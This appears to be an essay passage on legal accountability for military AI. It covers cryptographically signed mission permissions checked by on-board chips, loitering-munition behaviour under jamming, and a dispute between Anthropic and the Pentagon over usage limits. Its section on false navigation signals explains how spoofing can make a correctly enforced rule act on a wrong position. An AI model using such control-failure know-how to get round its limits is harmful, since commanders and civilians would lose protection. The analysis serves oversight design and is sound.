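Blycha and colleagues apply their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to defence, starting with who is responsible. Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for the actions and outcomes of each military function that uses AI. The officer may delegate authority, but each delegation and each transfer of accountability must be documented.

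Under AULA, the military would register every autonomous system and record its Accountable Officer in a legal instrument tied to the system. Each delegation down the chain of command would narrow the authority but keep that officer's name. If a lead drone directed a swarm, each drone would have its own entry, so an investigator could trace a drone's act back to the commander even after the drone was destroyed.

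The mission plan would also become a permission that software can check. A planner would write the usual order and pair its paragraphs with exact rules about what the system may do, under which conditions it may act, and whom it must notify. An officer would approve the plan with a cryptographic signature and be recorded as the person who set its limits. For some kinds of attack, the plan could require several designated officers to agree, each through a separately administered check.

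The paper illustrates this with an invented search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Before launch, the control system loads some of the rules into a chip on the drone. The chip checks every manoeuvre against them, even when the drone is out of radio contact. When contact returns, the drone sends its records. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later one, so its main example avoids the most difficult decisions.

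A plan can specify an area, a period and a class of target, such as tanks. It is much harder to write a rule for whether civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage, because that depends on how much the advantage matters at the time. A commander could make that judgment in advance for empty desert, but less easily for a town where people are moving about.

AULA would also have software reject intelligence whose source or integrity it cannot verify. At Minab, this check would have caught an altered satellite image but perhaps not a genuine old one, for which the plan would need an explicit rule about the image's age. The record of which data each attack relied on would still help an inquiry if the military released it.

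### When the link fails

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The commander authorizes it to attack tanks in a ten-square-kilometre area for 40 minutes. After ten minutes, the enemy jams its radio.

If a munition needs a person's approval for each strike, as Oktenli proposes for attacks that risk irreversible harm, it must abort when its communications are jammed, so an enemy can disarm it with a jammer. An enemy can plan around this automatic abort, just as Oktenli warns it can plan around slow human supervision.

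If the munition carries an AULA-style plan, it can keep attacking tanks for the remaining 30 minutes, so the jammer achieves less. But the commander cannot tell the munition about a ceasefire or refugees who have just entered the area, and so cannot fulfil the duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful. A shorter period reduces this risk but makes the weapon less useful. The right length depends on how quickly the situation could change, and might be minutes on a busy road or hours on the open sea.

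False navigation signals could cause a munition to calculate that it is inside its permitted area when it is over a town. The chip would apply the rule correctly to the wrong position, so secure hardware would not help. Trains correct their position at transponders on the track. A munition would similarly need a second source of position data, such as a comparison of the ground below with a stored map, and a rule to abort if the two sources disagreed. The Department of Defense counts jamming, false signals and decoys among the possible causes of a weapon's failure, so testers have to consider them.

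Failing closed can also kill people on one's own side. If a ship's defences wait for an approval that never comes, an incoming missile may hit the ship. The directive therefore exempts from senior review supervised systems that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. It also states that minimising failures does not mean never attacking.

The case for failing closed is usually stronger for an attack on a building, which will still be there after an analyst gets a new image. Commanders would object that delay can lose them the element of surprise, particularly on the first day of a war. That may justify a shorter wait for some targets, but not relying on old photographs indefinitely. One could set the default for each type of mission by comparing the harm from a wrong attack with the harm from a late one, a trade-off that nuclear planners also face. The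 permission should also specify what a weapon does after its attack is aborted, because a drone that runs out of fuel over a town is still dangerous.

### Who may limit the military's use of AI?

Anthropic's contract with the US defence department barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, and a legal battle followed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assesses the policy that resulted from this dispute. Nguyen used to lead responsible AI work at the National Security Agency, and Horowitz is the former official responsible for Directive 3000.09.

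President Trump's June memorandum supports the government's position. According to the White House text, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum requires agencies to use AI lawfully but does not specify who decides which uses are lawful. Nguyen names the laboratory, the executive, the courts and Congress as candidates.

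A supplier knows its model's weaknesses and can refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, but it has no public mandate to decide how a country fights. A commander can also reasonably reject a supplier that could switch off a system during a mission. A contractual limit is different because the military knows about it beforehand and can choose another product. The memorandum discourages both contractual limits and a supplier's ability to switch off a system.

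Suppliers' limits are also weaker than they may appear. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, so the limits would bind the military only if every capable supplier insisted on them. A ban on autonomous weapons also might not have covered Maven, where a human is supposed to make the final decision. Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role at Minab suggests that suppliers may be unable to tell whether the military is keeping within their limits.

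A commander has lawful authority over a strike and can be held accountable for it, but should not set the limits of that authority. Citigroup's traders were able to raise their own limits, and an armed force under pressure has stronger reasons to do so. The memorandum says that commanders remain accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The only protection it gives foreign civilians in a strike is its general requirement that AI systems operate lawfully.

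Horowitz thinks the emphasis on commanders' accountability is right and continues earlier policy. He doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out and warns that human accountability works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks.

A legislature has the strongest claim to set general limits, because it can bind suppliers, commanders and the executive through a public process. Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent tests and to write into law both the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the Pentagon's revised weapons rules, once those are issued. A law could also require the authorization records needed to investigate a strike. Suppliers could still refuse work, and commanders would still decide on individual attacks within the law.

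Congress is slow, and the Pentagon is not waiting for it to act. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but an internal memo of 30 November states that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).
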